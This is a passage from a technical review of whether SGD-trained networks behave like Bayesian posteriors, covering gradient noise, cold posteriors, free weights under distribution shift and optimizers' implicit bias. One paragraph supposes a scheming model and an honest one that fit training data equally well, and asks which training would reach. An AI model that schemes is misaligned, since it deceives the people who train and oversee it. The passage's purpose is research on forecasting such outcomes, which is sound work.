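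Adaptive optimizers such as Adam partly correct for uneven noise. Adam divides each weight's step by the root mean square of its recent gradients, which are mostly noise near a minimum. If the noise variance is 100 times larger in the sharp direction, its square root is 10 times larger, so Adam's steps are 10 times longer in the flat direction. The variance of the weights is then 10 times larger in the flat direction than in the sharp one, whereas the two are equal under SGD and differ by a factor of 100 in the posterior. To match the posterior, an optimizer would have to divide by the noise variance itself, as in the exact result of Mandt and colleagues, instead of its square root. Adam also adjusts each weight separately, but a direction of high or low curvature usually involves many weights.

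### The time needed to change basins

The analysis so far concerns a single minimum. For SGD to end up in different basins in proportion to their posterior probabilities, it would have to cross between them many times. The mixing time of a process is how long it takes for its state to become nearly independent of where it started.

Mixing can be slow even inside one basin. With a step size of 0.001, the effect of SGD's starting position fades after about ten steps in a direction of curvature 100, about a thousand steps in a direction of curvature 1, and about ten million steps in a direction of curvature 0.0001.

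Crossing a barrier between basins takes far longer, because the noise has to push the weights uphill many times in a row. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for a broad class of loss functions. It assigns each connected set of minima an energy that depends on both the loss and the noise. In the long run, SGD's probability of being near a set with energy E is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η), where η is the step size and acts as the temperature. The set with the lowest energy may not have the lowest loss.

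This resembles a posterior, but the odds between basins can be quite different. If two basins have equal loss, their posterior odds depend on their volumes and not on SGD's step size. In the result of Azizian and colleagues, halving the step size squares the odds. An energy difference of 0.05 gives odds of about 150 to 1 at a step size of 0.01 and about 22,000 to 1 at 0.005. SGD can also favour the smaller basin if the noise makes the larger one easier to leave.

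These odds also describe only the very long run. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the time SGD takes to reach the lowest minimum depends largely on the obstacles along the way that are hardest to cross. As a rough guide, the time to cross a barrier of height E grows like exp(E/η), where η is the step size. For a barrier of 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 at a step size of 0.01 and about 10^43 at 0.001.

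Starting training with large steps and shrinking them later doesn't ensure that SGD chooses between basins with the posterior's odds. Large steps make barriers easy to cross, and at a step size of 0.1 the factor for the same barrier is only 2.7. SGD might therefore explore many basins early on and then stay in a good one, but the odds between basins would reflect the noise at the moment when crossing became too slow. The theory of Azizian and colleagues also assumes noise in every direction at every point, an assumption that fails if the noise vanishes once the network fits its data.

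### A porous-medium model of late training

The calculation by Mandt and colleagues requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, but in real networks the loss is flat in many directions. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) drops this requirement. It compares late training to water seeping through soil, where the shape of the pores limits how far the water gets.

In ordinary diffusion, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of time. Late in training the weights usually move more slowly than that, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe the distance as growing like t^(1/k), with k above 2. They set

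k = 2λ / s

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, and s, the spectral dimension, measures how quickly SGD reaches new low-loss weights. They then derive a diffusion coefficient, D = ξ^(2−k), where ξ is the length scale over which one averages the motion. In a region where D is roughly constant, the steady state is proportional to

exp(−γL(w) / D)

where L is the average loss and γ sets the strength of the pull downhill. The likelihood in the posterior is exp(−nL(w)), so the steady state has the form of a tempered posterior, one at a temperature other than 1. The temperature is nD/γ and depends on how easily SGD can move through that part of weight space. Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude that SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in some areas because it cannot reasonably reach the others.

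In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) limit the claim to "vanilla SGD" and to the local steady-state distribution "(if it exists)". No steady state exists if the weights keep drifting, even at a slow constant speed. The theory also assumes large batches and small steps, and it does not cover Adam, whose spectral dimension can change during training.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker's treatment of uneven noise is a weak point. They replace the noise in all directions with a single number, and justify this by proving that the error becomes arbitrarily small as the step size shrinks or the batch grows. But the noise itself shrinks just as fast. If it is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, it stays 100 times stronger at every step size, and this ratio pulls SGD away from the posterior in the two-direction example.

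The steady state also contains no prior. To get a posterior, one raises the steady state to a power and multiplies the result by a prior of one's choice. In the Bayesian picture, the prior determines the relative probability of solutions that fit equally well, so this result cannot show that SGD uses the prior given by its starting weights.

Their experiments test the motion of the weights more convincingly than the link to the posterior. For three small language models with 1 to 33 million weights, the predicted growth in how far the weights travel fitted the measurements with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. This fit does not show that the final distribution of the weights is a tempered posterior.

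Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 small networks to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics ended in each. SGD favoured one cluster more than the Langevin sampler did. After they corrected for temperature, the two distributions agreed almost completely, with a KL divergence of 0.009, where 0 means identical.

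This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They started the Langevin sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ, so it had little chance of finding basins that SGD had missed. They also chose the value of ξ that made the theory best fit the SGD results. This choice affects the direction of the correction as well as its size. The formula makes diffusion faster where λ is low if ξ is above 1, and where λ is high if ξ is below 1, as with the 0.5 they used.

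### Drift along connected solutions

Larsson's August 2026 theorem gives a more rigorous account of how noise moves the weights along flat directions. Its idealised optimizer is Langevin dynamics confined to the zero set of the loss, which is the set of all weights with zero loss. Larsson divides this set into layers by λ and, where λ is equal, by a second number. The theorem identifies a well-defined random motion on each layer. This motion can leave its layer only by reaching a more singular one, where more of the surrounding volume has low loss. A process pieced together from these motions would end in the most singular layer it can reach without leaving the zero set.

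On the loss x⁴y², the weights drift along the x-axis to the y-axis because the channel of low-loss weights around the x-axis gets wider towards the origin, in proportion to 1/x². Random motion carries the weights towards the wider part simply because there is more room there. The resulting pull is 2/x, so it is 20 at a distance of 0.1 from the origin and 200 at 0.01.

Here noise does favour volume, as the Bayesian picture requires, and the weights do not have to cross any barrier. But if the zero set consists of separate pieces, the weights stay on the piece where they started, even if another has a much lower λ. The proof's requirement of equal noise also matters, because noise proportional to curvature would have no component along the x-axis, where the curvature is zero. Larsson says the method does not cover this kind of noise and names it as a case of particular interest.

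### What gradient noise can explain

Gradient noise therefore gives the weight reading some support within a single basin. SGD can approximate the local posterior if its step size is small and constant, its noise is equally strong in every direction or its updates correct for the differences, and it runs long enough for the distribution of its weights to settle. Standard training usually fails to meet several of these conditions. The basin reading gets much less support, because SGD rarely has time to move between well-separated basins, and even if it did, volume alone would not determine which basin it reached.

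A stationary distribution also can't easily explain the close match that Mingard and colleagues found on handwritten digits, because they stopped each run as soon as the network made no training errors, before the weights had much time to settle among the solutions. The match more probably comes from the first descent from random starting weights, as in their informal argument about basin size. That explanation is compatible with the function reading, but it needs evidence other than theorems about gradient noise.

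Whether the competing solutions are connected therefore matters for alignment. Suppose an honest model and a scheming one both fit the training data perfectly. If a high barrier separates them, the start of training largely determines which one results, and further training with small steps will seldom change it. If a path of equally good solutions connects them, noise can move a network from one to the other long after the loss has stopped falling. Under Larsson's assumptions, the network would drift towards whichever solution has the lower λ, honest or scheming.

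## Cold posteriors and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

At best, gradient noise makes SGD resemble a posterior at some temperature, which need not be 1. The temperature affects forecasts because it determines how much a region's larger volume can offset its higher loss. Bayesian neural networks have often predicted better at temperatures well below 1. Since 2020, researchers have debated why, and whether the posterior at T = 1 is useful at all.

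### What cooling does

Let U(w) again be the total training loss minus the logarithm of the prior. The posterior at temperature T is proportional to

exp(−U(w) / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. If two settings of the weights differ in U by 2, the odds in favour of the one with lower U are 7.4 to 1 at T = 1, 55 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 2.7 to 1 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the weights with the lowest U, which is the posterior's peak.

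Cooling to T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. Raising a bell-curve prior to the tenth power divides its variance by ten. Some researchers sharpen only the likelihood. *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (Aitchison, 2020) calls the result "tempered", calls it "cold" when the prior is sharpened too, and shows that with bell-curve priors the two differ only in the prior's variance. In guess and check with error-free labels, the likelihood is always 0 or 1, so sharpening it changes nothing.

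If the prior and likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. So if lowering T below 1 improves predictions, something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

### The discovery that colder is better

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, studied two networks. ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, classified colour photographs from CIFAR-10. A smaller network that combined convolution with an LSTM classified film reviews from IMDB.

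They sampled networks using a form of Langevin dynamics with small batches and momentum. At T = 0, its simplest form is ordinary SGD with momentum, and raising T adds noise. To make the simulation more accurate, they adjusted the scale of the updates for each layer and repeatedly lowered the step size towards zero. For CIFAR-10, they kept one network at the end of each cycle of 50 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 networks.

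At T = 1, this average predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. On the photographs, predictions improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 they were better than at T = 1. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used low temperatures, one of them because of a programming mistake, and they knew of no published Bayesian neural network that did well at T = 1.

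Several checks tested whether bad sampling explained the advantage of temperatures below 1. Two statistics with known values under an accurate simulation matched those values. On artificial data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 has to be best on average, the sampler agreed with a more exact method and did best at T = 1, although those networks had only ten units per layer. In the original comparison, temperatures below 1 did better than T = 1 at every batch size tested, and still did better when the results were extrapolated to an infinite number of sampled networks.

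That left the prior as a possible cause. A ResNet-20 with weights drawn from the prior tends to assign almost every photograph to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect, and Wenzel and colleagues did not determine its cause.

### Data augmentation, curated labels and other causes

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that needs much more computation. It treats the weights as a particle sliding over the surface of U, computes each gradient on the whole training set, and accepts or rejects each proposed point to correct for errors in the simulated motion. They ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips, and the CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

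At T = 1, the posterior average labelled 89.6% of test photographs correctly, against 83.4% for one SGD network and 88.5% for an average of 50 such networks. On the film reviews, accuracy was highest at T = 1 among the six temperatures tested. Different runs of the sampler made similar predictions, but some weights had clearly not mixed, so the runs may not cover separate basins in proportion to their probability.

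Wenzel and colleagues had used data augmentation, which shows the network randomly flipped and shifted copies of each photograph. To find out why the two groups disagreed, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran the earlier code with and without it. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, with a method that treats each image separately. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

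| Normalisation | Data augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Separate | Yes | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Batch | No | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Separate | No | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling helps in both rows with augmentation and hurts in both rows without it. This is plausibly because the altered copies carry some extra information, but the likelihood still counts each photograph once, and cooling gives the data more weight.

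This is a convincing explanation of the CIFAR-10 result, but it makes the posterior look a little better than it should. Practitioners use augmentation because it works. The SGD network of Wenzel and colleagues, trained with augmentation, reached 92.2%, higher than the posterior average reached without it, although the two networks and training sets were not quite identical. Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, where neither group used it. The sampler is the more likely cause there. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran the earlier code with default settings, they got 85.5% at T = 1, not the 81% in the original report.

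Aitchison attributes the cold posterior effect to the way image datasets are labelled, because the people who build them tend to throw out ambiguous pictures. Suppose that S people label each picture independently, and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. If a network gives a probability of p that one person chooses the agreed label, the probability that all S choose it is p^S, which is the likelihood at a temperature of 1/S. For example, if a picture is labelled "cat", the likelihood under a network that gives "cat" 0.9 is 1.5 times the likelihood under one that gives it 0.6 with one labeller, and 3.4 times with three.

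Aitchison tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. Training on one label per image produced a large cold posterior effect, and training on all the labels nearly removed it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, as Aitchison more or less concedes, because 50 labels strengthen the likelihood in much the same way as cooling does. Two other tests provide stronger evidence. Randomising some of the labels weakened the effect and eventually reversed it. On photographs of galaxies, cooling helped much more when the dataset contained only the galaxies that volunteers agreed on than when it contained a random selection.

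In *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* (2024), Yijie Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that cooling helps only when the posterior at T = 1 fits the data less closely than it should, whatever the reason. Augmentation and curated labels both fit this description because the likelihood gives the data too little weight in each case. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026), which analyses an exactly solvable generative model, reports a result that also fits. In that model, the best temperature is below 1 when the prior is strong and above 1 when it is weak, and experiments with a Bayesian image-generation method showed the same shift.

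Approximate sampling can also create the effect on its own. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) studies a popular approximation that treats the weights as independent. In the cases it analyses, the approximation makes predictions too uncertain, and cooling it by the right amount recovers the predictions of the exact posterior at T = 1. Someone who saw only the approximation's results might wrongly conclude that the exact posterior needed cooling.

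Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, treat the question of cold posteriors as largely settled. They attribute much of the effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood in classification, rather than to a flawed posterior. They are arguing in favour of sampling, and they rely on earlier experiments for this point.

### Cases where the effect persists

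In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found the cold posterior effect in Bayesian Q-learning without data augmentation. In Q-learning, an agent learns to predict the total future reward of each action. In the Bayesian version, the agent keeps a posterior over the networks that could make this prediction. It draws one network at a time and acts on that network's predictions, so its uncertainty leads it to explore. Cooling the posterior should be risky here because an overconfident agent may stop exploring too soon.

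Van der Vaart and colleagues nonetheless found that lower temperatures gave higher scores in four small video games, even in the game where they had tuned the agent's settings for T = 1. The prior was part of the problem. Trained weights had more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, and a prior fitted to weights from other tasks almost eliminated the difference in scores in three games.

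The standard likelihood was also wrong. It assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve, and statistical tests rejected this in all 19 environments examined. With a likelihood fitted to each game's real errors, T = 1 beat T = 0 in every game but one, where the agent learned nothing at either temperature. But all the agents with a fitted likelihood scored far below those with only the improved prior, so T = 1 did better mainly because the fitted likelihood made training at T = 0 difficult.

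There is some disagreement about images too. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work from 2022 arguing that the effect depends on the architecture and that data augmentation does not explain it in every model.

### What the effect shows about SGD

The cold posterior effect is a difference in predictive performance between posteriors at different temperatures. It is relevant to whether the true posterior predicts well, but SGD is not part of the comparison. How well a posterior predicts does not determine how well it describes the networks that training finds.

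The comparison with a single SGD network is more useful because the cross-entropy of an average prediction is never higher than the average cross-entropy of the individual predictions. For example, if two networks give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average prediction gives it 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69, while their separate losses average 1.20. So if SGD networks were draws from the posterior at T = 1, they could not typically have a lower cross-entropy than the posterior average. Where SGD does better and the sampling is accurate, the weight reading fails at T = 1.

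When the posterior average performs better, as it did for Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, the result is compatible with the weight reading but hardly supports it. They report that their posterior samples were individually worse than SGD networks and that averaging made up the difference. They also describe cold posteriors as concentrating on solutions similar to those SGD finds, but the similarity is in quality. SGD's noise acts like a different temperature in different directions, so no single value of T would make the posterior describe SGD.

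### Temperature and the volume of basins

Suppose one basin has e^20 times the volume of another, but its energy U is higher by 5. Suppose also that both basins curve upwards in the same number of directions, so cooling shrinks the occupied part of each by the same factor. The log odds in favour of the larger basin are then 20 − 5/T.

| Temperature | Advantage from volume | Cost of higher energy | Odds |
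|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | e^15 to 1 for the larger basin |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | e^10 to 1 for the larger basin |
| 0.25 | 20 | 20 | Even |
| 0.1 | 20 | 50 | e^30 to 1 for the smaller basin |

With the same network, data and basins, the larger basin is about three million times as probable as the smaller one at T = 1, but about ten trillion times less probable at T = 0.1. An argument that training will find a certain kind of solution because it fills more of weight space is therefore incomplete without a temperature, unless the solutions have the same energy.

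If the basins differ in their local learning coefficient λ, cooling also changes the volume term, because the occupied volume shrinks roughly as T^λ. Suppose the larger basin's λ is lower by 20. Cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 then adds about 46 to its log-odds, so it still outweighs the other basin at T = 0.1, by a factor of e^16. The other basin eventually outweighs it as T approaches zero, because the energy term grows much faster than the volume term.

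The same calculation affects the argument that finite data favour misaligned solutions. In the earlier example with 10,000 training examples, the posterior favoured a simple solution over a more accurate, complex one by 10^157 to 1. Sharpening the likelihood to T = 0.1 acts like having 100,000 examples, and the posterior then favours the complex solution by about 10^184 to 1. If the simple solution is a shortcut that breaks some of the developer's rules, the forecast at T = 1 overstates the risk of misalignment for a training process that behaves like the colder posterior.

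Cooling the posterior is less of a problem for arguments comparing two solutions that fit the data equally well. If the solutions also have equal prior densities, their energy difference is zero at every temperature, so cooling affects the comparison only through λ.

Raising the probabilities of whole functions to a power, as in Mingard's summary of the small-network experiments, differs from cooling the weights because it multiplies the volume advantage as well as the energy penalty. In the example, a power of 10 would turn e^15 into e^150. The ranking of the functions stays the same, whereas cooling the weights can reverse it.

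### Posterior networks on corrupted images

All the accuracies so far come from test images like the training images, but alignment forecasts are mostly about inputs that differ from the training data. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues got an unexpected result when they tested their CIFAR-10 networks on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. The table also gives agreement, the percentage of images on which a method's top label matches that of the posterior average. For the posterior itself, agreement is measured between one run of the sampler and the other two.

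| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, ordinary images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 89.6 | 70.9 | 94.0 | 86.0 |
| One SGD network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 85.5 | 72.0 |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 79.3 |

The posterior average starts six points ahead of a single SGD network and ends level with it. It falls behind at high intensities. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, in which a person can still recognise the objects, it got 44% right, compared with 69% for the SGD network.

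The agreement figures for the 50 SGD networks are a rare test of the function reading on unfamiliar inputs. If training reached each function with its posterior probability, an average of many trained networks should match the posterior average about as well as separate runs of the sampler match one another. The SGD average's agreement falls short of that by 2.5 percentage points on ordinary images and by 6.7 on corrupted ones. The resemblance between SGD and the posterior therefore weakens under distribution shift, and someone who checked only ordinary test images would overestimate it on corrupted ones.

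Individual posterior samples did even worse. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, an SGD network had an accuracy near 60% under heavy random noise, while a single posterior sample had about 20%. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.001 eliminated this difference.

### Weights that the data leave free

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found the main reason in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In the MNIST digits, the corner pixels are always black, so their value is zero. A weight connecting such a pixel to a hidden unit is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the training loss. Its posterior is therefore identical to its prior, and every posterior sample gives it a random value. If noise lights up the corner at test time, the network multiplies the pixel's value by that random weight and passes the result on.

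Suppose 100 such pixels feed into a hidden unit, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. If all 100 are set to 1, the unit's input shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1, which can easily outweigh the digit's effect on that input.

SGD networks avoid this problem because of weight decay, a standard setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. If the training data don't push a pixel's weight in any direction, the weight shrinks until the pixel has no effect on the network's output. Weight decay corresponds to a bell-curve prior centred on zero, so SGD and the sampler were using the same kind of prior. However, SGD moves these weights to the centre of the prior instead of reproducing its whole spread as the sampler does.

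The same problem can arise with pixels that aren't always black. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed linear relation between the inputs. They extend the proof to convolutional networks, where the relation has to hold within the small patches that the filters cover. They confirmed the effect by adding noise to images of digits. Noise along directions in which the training images hardly vary badly hurt the posterior average's performance but barely affected the SGD network's. The two were similarly robust to noise along the directions of greatest variation.

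This explains why some corruptions reduce accuracy more than others. Shifting a digit sideways preserves the relations between pixels within small patches, and convolutional posteriors performed well on shifted digits. Random noise disrupts these relations. In a fully connected network, noise cut the posterior average's accuracy from 98.2% to 43.2%, and the SGD network's from 98.5% to 70.6%.

It also explains part of what cooling does. At T = 0.01, the standard deviation of a free weight is a tenth of its value at T = 1, so the random shift in the example falls from 1 to 0.1. This requires cooling the prior, because a sharper likelihood has no effect on a weight that the likelihood does not depend on. In the experiments, cooling improved performance on several kinds of noise, but it had little effect on most other corruptions and reduced performance on some. A prior that gives low variance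 to directions in which the training inputs barely vary worked better. With this prior, the posterior average came close to the performance of an average of ten SGD networks, though it still did worse than a single SGD network on some corruptions.

Without weight decay, a free weight keeps its initial value because its gradient is always zero. If the initial weights are drawn from the prior, the weight's distribution after SGD therefore matches the posterior exactly. The Bayesian picture's accuracy for these weights thus depends on weight decay, which people seldom mention when they argue from volume.

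Small datasets leave more directions free. With 50 training digits, the posterior average got 53.4% of test digits right and SGD got 66.4%. With 1,000 training digits, both got about 90%. This may partly explain why SGD beat guess and check so clearly when Peleg and Hein used only 16 images, although they compared single networks and used a different sampler.

Free weights can lead to false alarms about alignment when a developer uses posterior samples to predict how a trained network will react to a signal that never occurs in training. The samples would react at random, some of them badly, while a network trained with weight decay might not react at all.

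When a signal does occur in training and predicts the right answer, the data constrain its weights. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this by adding ten pixels that revealed the correct label to the training digits, but not to the test digits. Much as in the example of colour and shape, a network can learn either the pixels or the digit. A single convolutional network trained with SGD classified 48.6% of the test digits correctly, the posterior average 64.3%, and an average of ten SGD networks 73.0%. A developer who used the posterior average to predict how one trained network would perform without the added pixels would have overestimated its accuracy by almost 16 percentage points. Averaging probably accounts for much of that error, since the average of SGD networks did even better. For a fully connected network, the three figures differed little (88.7%, 90.8% and 88.7%).

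## How the optimizer chooses among solutions that fit equally well

When several solutions fit the training data perfectly, the posterior favours some over others only because of the prior. In real training, the solution also depends on the update rule, and two rules can lead from the same starting weights to different solutions. Researchers call an update rule's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others the implicit bias of the optimizer. This bias can appear even in a model with two weights.

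### Two weights and one training example

Suppose a model computes a × x₁ + b × x₂, and the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and a target of 2. Every pair of weights (a, b) with 2a + b = 2 fits perfectly, including (1, 0) and (0, 2). For the new input (0, 1), the model outputs b, so the first pair gives 0 and the second gives 2.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so a moves twice as fast as b. Starting from zero, it stops at (0.8, 0.4), the solution closest to the start. Sign descent, a simple relative of Adam, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so it moves both weights at the same speed. It stops at (2/3, 2/3), the solution whose larger weight is as small as possible.

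In the Bayesian comparison, each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior is then a normal distribution along the line of solutions, centred on (0.8, 0.4). For a fair comparison, the optimizers should also start from random draws from this prior. The table assumes that they take very small steps.

| Method | Centre of the solutions | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 |
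| Sign descent from zero | (0.667, 0.667) | 0.667 |
| Posterior | (0.8, 0.4) | mean 0.4, variance 0.8 |
| Gradient descent from random weights | (0.8, 0.4) | mean 0.4, variance 0.8 |
| Sign descent from random weights | (0.667, 0.667) | mean 0.667, variance 0.889 |

Here gradient descent from random weights samples the posterior exactly, because it moves the weights straight towards the line of solutions and doesn't change their random position along it. Sign descent approaches the line at an angle, which shifts that position. The optimizer therefore affects which solution training reaches, even though the model, data, prior and quality of fit are the same in both cases.

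The two distributions overlap heavily, but their tails differ. The posterior probability of an output above 2 is 3.7%, but sign descent produces such a model 7.9% of the time, so the posterior would understate the risk if those outputs were dangerous. It would overstate the risk if outputs below −1 were dangerous, since their posterior probability is 5.9% and sign descent produces them 3.9% of the time.

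### Maximum-margin theorems

Mathematicians have proved results of this kind for linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the products and use the sign of the total as the label. The theorems require linearly separable data, meaning that at least one such classifier labels every training example correctly. When there are more inputs than training examples, infinitely many weight directions usually label every example correctly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that some of these generalise well and others do not.

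The weights never settle in this setting. Once every example is on the right side, making all the weights larger raises the classifier's confidence and lowers the loss for ever, so only the direction of the weights can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest margin:

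margin = (smallest correct-side output on any training example) / (size of the weights)

For gradient descent, size means the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The loss on a correctly labelled example shrinks exponentially with its output. If two examples have outputs of 10 and 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much to the loss, so the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the maximum margin as the counterpart of the smallest-norm solution in regression, which gradient descent found in the two-weight example.

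According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the limit does not depend on the starting weights, or on the step size if it is small enough. But the distance to the limit shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance requires squaring t.

Adam has a different limit. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved that it maximises the margin when the size of the weights is measured by the largest absolute value of any single weight (the max norm). Their theorem covers linear models trained on the full dataset at every step, with step sizes that shrink to zero slowly enough for their sum to be infinite. The theorem also requires Adam's average of squared gradients to have at least as long a memory as its average of gradients.

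With the inputs from the two-weight example, the choice of optimizer can determine the label a new input gets. When the only training example is (2, 1), with a positive label, gradient descent converges to the direction (2, 1) and Adam to (1, 1). For the new input (−2, 3), gradient descent's classifier outputs −1 and Adam's outputs +1, so one always gives the negative label and the other the positive, whatever the starting weights. Guess and check with a prior that treats all directions alike would give the positive label 46% of the time, so a forecast of nearly even odds would be wrong about both optimizers.

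Zhang, Zou and Cao leave out Adam's stability constant, a small number (10⁻⁸ by default) that prevents division by zero. Earlier work had shown that with any positive constant, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent and maximises the Euclidean margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, reconcile the two results by working out how long Adam spends in each of two phases. While the gradients are much larger than the constant, Adam behaves like sign descent and nearly maximises the max-norm margin. Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient, but by then the weights are large and their direction changes very slowly.

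If the step size falls as 1/√t, the steps become gradient-like after a time that grows as the square of log(1/ε), where ε is the constant. For the default value, that square is about 340, ignoring an unknown constant factor. The time to reach a clearly better Euclidean margin grows as a power of 1/ε, which is 100 million by default, or exponentially if the step size falls as 1/t. Any realistic run might therefore end with a max-norm classifier, although a developer who knew only the final limit would expect a gradient-descent one. Fan and Szepesvári point out that the late change can improve or worsen accuracy on new data, long after the training errors have disappeared.

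Batch size also affects which solution the optimizer reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam maximises the Euclidean margin when it processes one example at a time. More generally, when this version of Adam averages squared gradients over a very long history, the margin it maximises is measured in a norm that depends on the data. Signum, a form of sign descent with momentum, is biased towards a large max-norm margin at every batch size.

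The same line of work covers Muon, a recent optimizer now popular for training language models. Muon treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and rescales it so that the update is equally strong in all the directions of the gradient. In its idealised form, Muon maximises a margin based on the spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch any input. The practical version approximates the rescaling with a few rounds of a calculation that needs less compute. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines when this approximation makes Muon lose its spectral preference. The answer depends on details such as the number of rounds and a small stability constant.

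These theorems are exact but narrow. For networks with several layers, the known results mostly show that training approaches a point satisfying the conditions for a locally best margin. There may be many such points, and the theorems don't identify which one training reaches. They prove that an optimizer can favor some solutions over others independently of the prior, but they don't show how much this matters in large networks.

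### Equal error with different predictions

The position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have judged optimizers too much by their speed. When a problem has a single minimum, optimizers can differ only in how fast they reach it. A neural network has many minima, and the paper argues that the optimizer limits which functions the network can learn in training, out of all those it could compute.

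In their main experiment, Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changes to one weight affect the gradients of others. The networks started from identical weights, with settings tuned separately for each optimizer. By the end, the Shampoo networks had the best average accuracy across the three versions because they had forgotten less. Their hidden layers also represented the images in fewer dimensions. When another network learned the digits two at a time with Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the step size did not help. Pascanu and colleagues present these results more as illustrations than as proof, and the networks learned the tasks one after another instead of fitting a single fixed dataset.

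In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison, using networks that predicted how much the share prices of S&P 500 companies would fluctuate the next day. They trained each of four architectures with each of three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon), using 13 random seeds per combination, and tested the networks on 564,795 held-out observations. In 59 of the 66 pairwise comparisons between combinations, the average errors were statistically indistinguishable. A simple linear formula did slightly better than all of the networks.

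Cortesi and colleagues then gave different optimizers the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the networks' predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs with one optimizer. The exception was Adam against Muon on transformers. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

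These differences affected how much a trader following the forecasts would buy and sell. Two networks of the same architecture gave portfolios with nearly equal returns relative to risk, but one required the trader to replace 16.3% of the portfolio every day and the other 10.5%. Which optimizer led to less trading depended on the architecture. The test included data from the training period, so it is better evidence of differences in behaviour than of future profits.

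The study is strong evidence that networks with equal error can learn different functions. It is somewhat weaker evidence about the effect of update rules alone, because Cortesi and colleagues tuned both weight decay and step size separately for each combination. Weight decay corresponds to a prior, so some of the difference between the functions may come from the prior rather than the update rule.

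They also found a sign that SGD had not settled into a minimum. When they cut the step size to a tenth in one kind of network, the sharpest curvature of the loss rose from about 29 to 85 and the loss kept falling. The larger steps had been keeping the weights out of sharper regions with lower loss. If SGD had been moving randomly around a fixed minimum, as in the analysis by Mandt and colleagues, smaller steps would have narrowed the movement without changing the curvature.

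### Simple and spurious features

For alignment, it matters more which features of the input a network uses. A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. In the example of circles and squares, colour is spurious if the developer wanted the network to learn shape.

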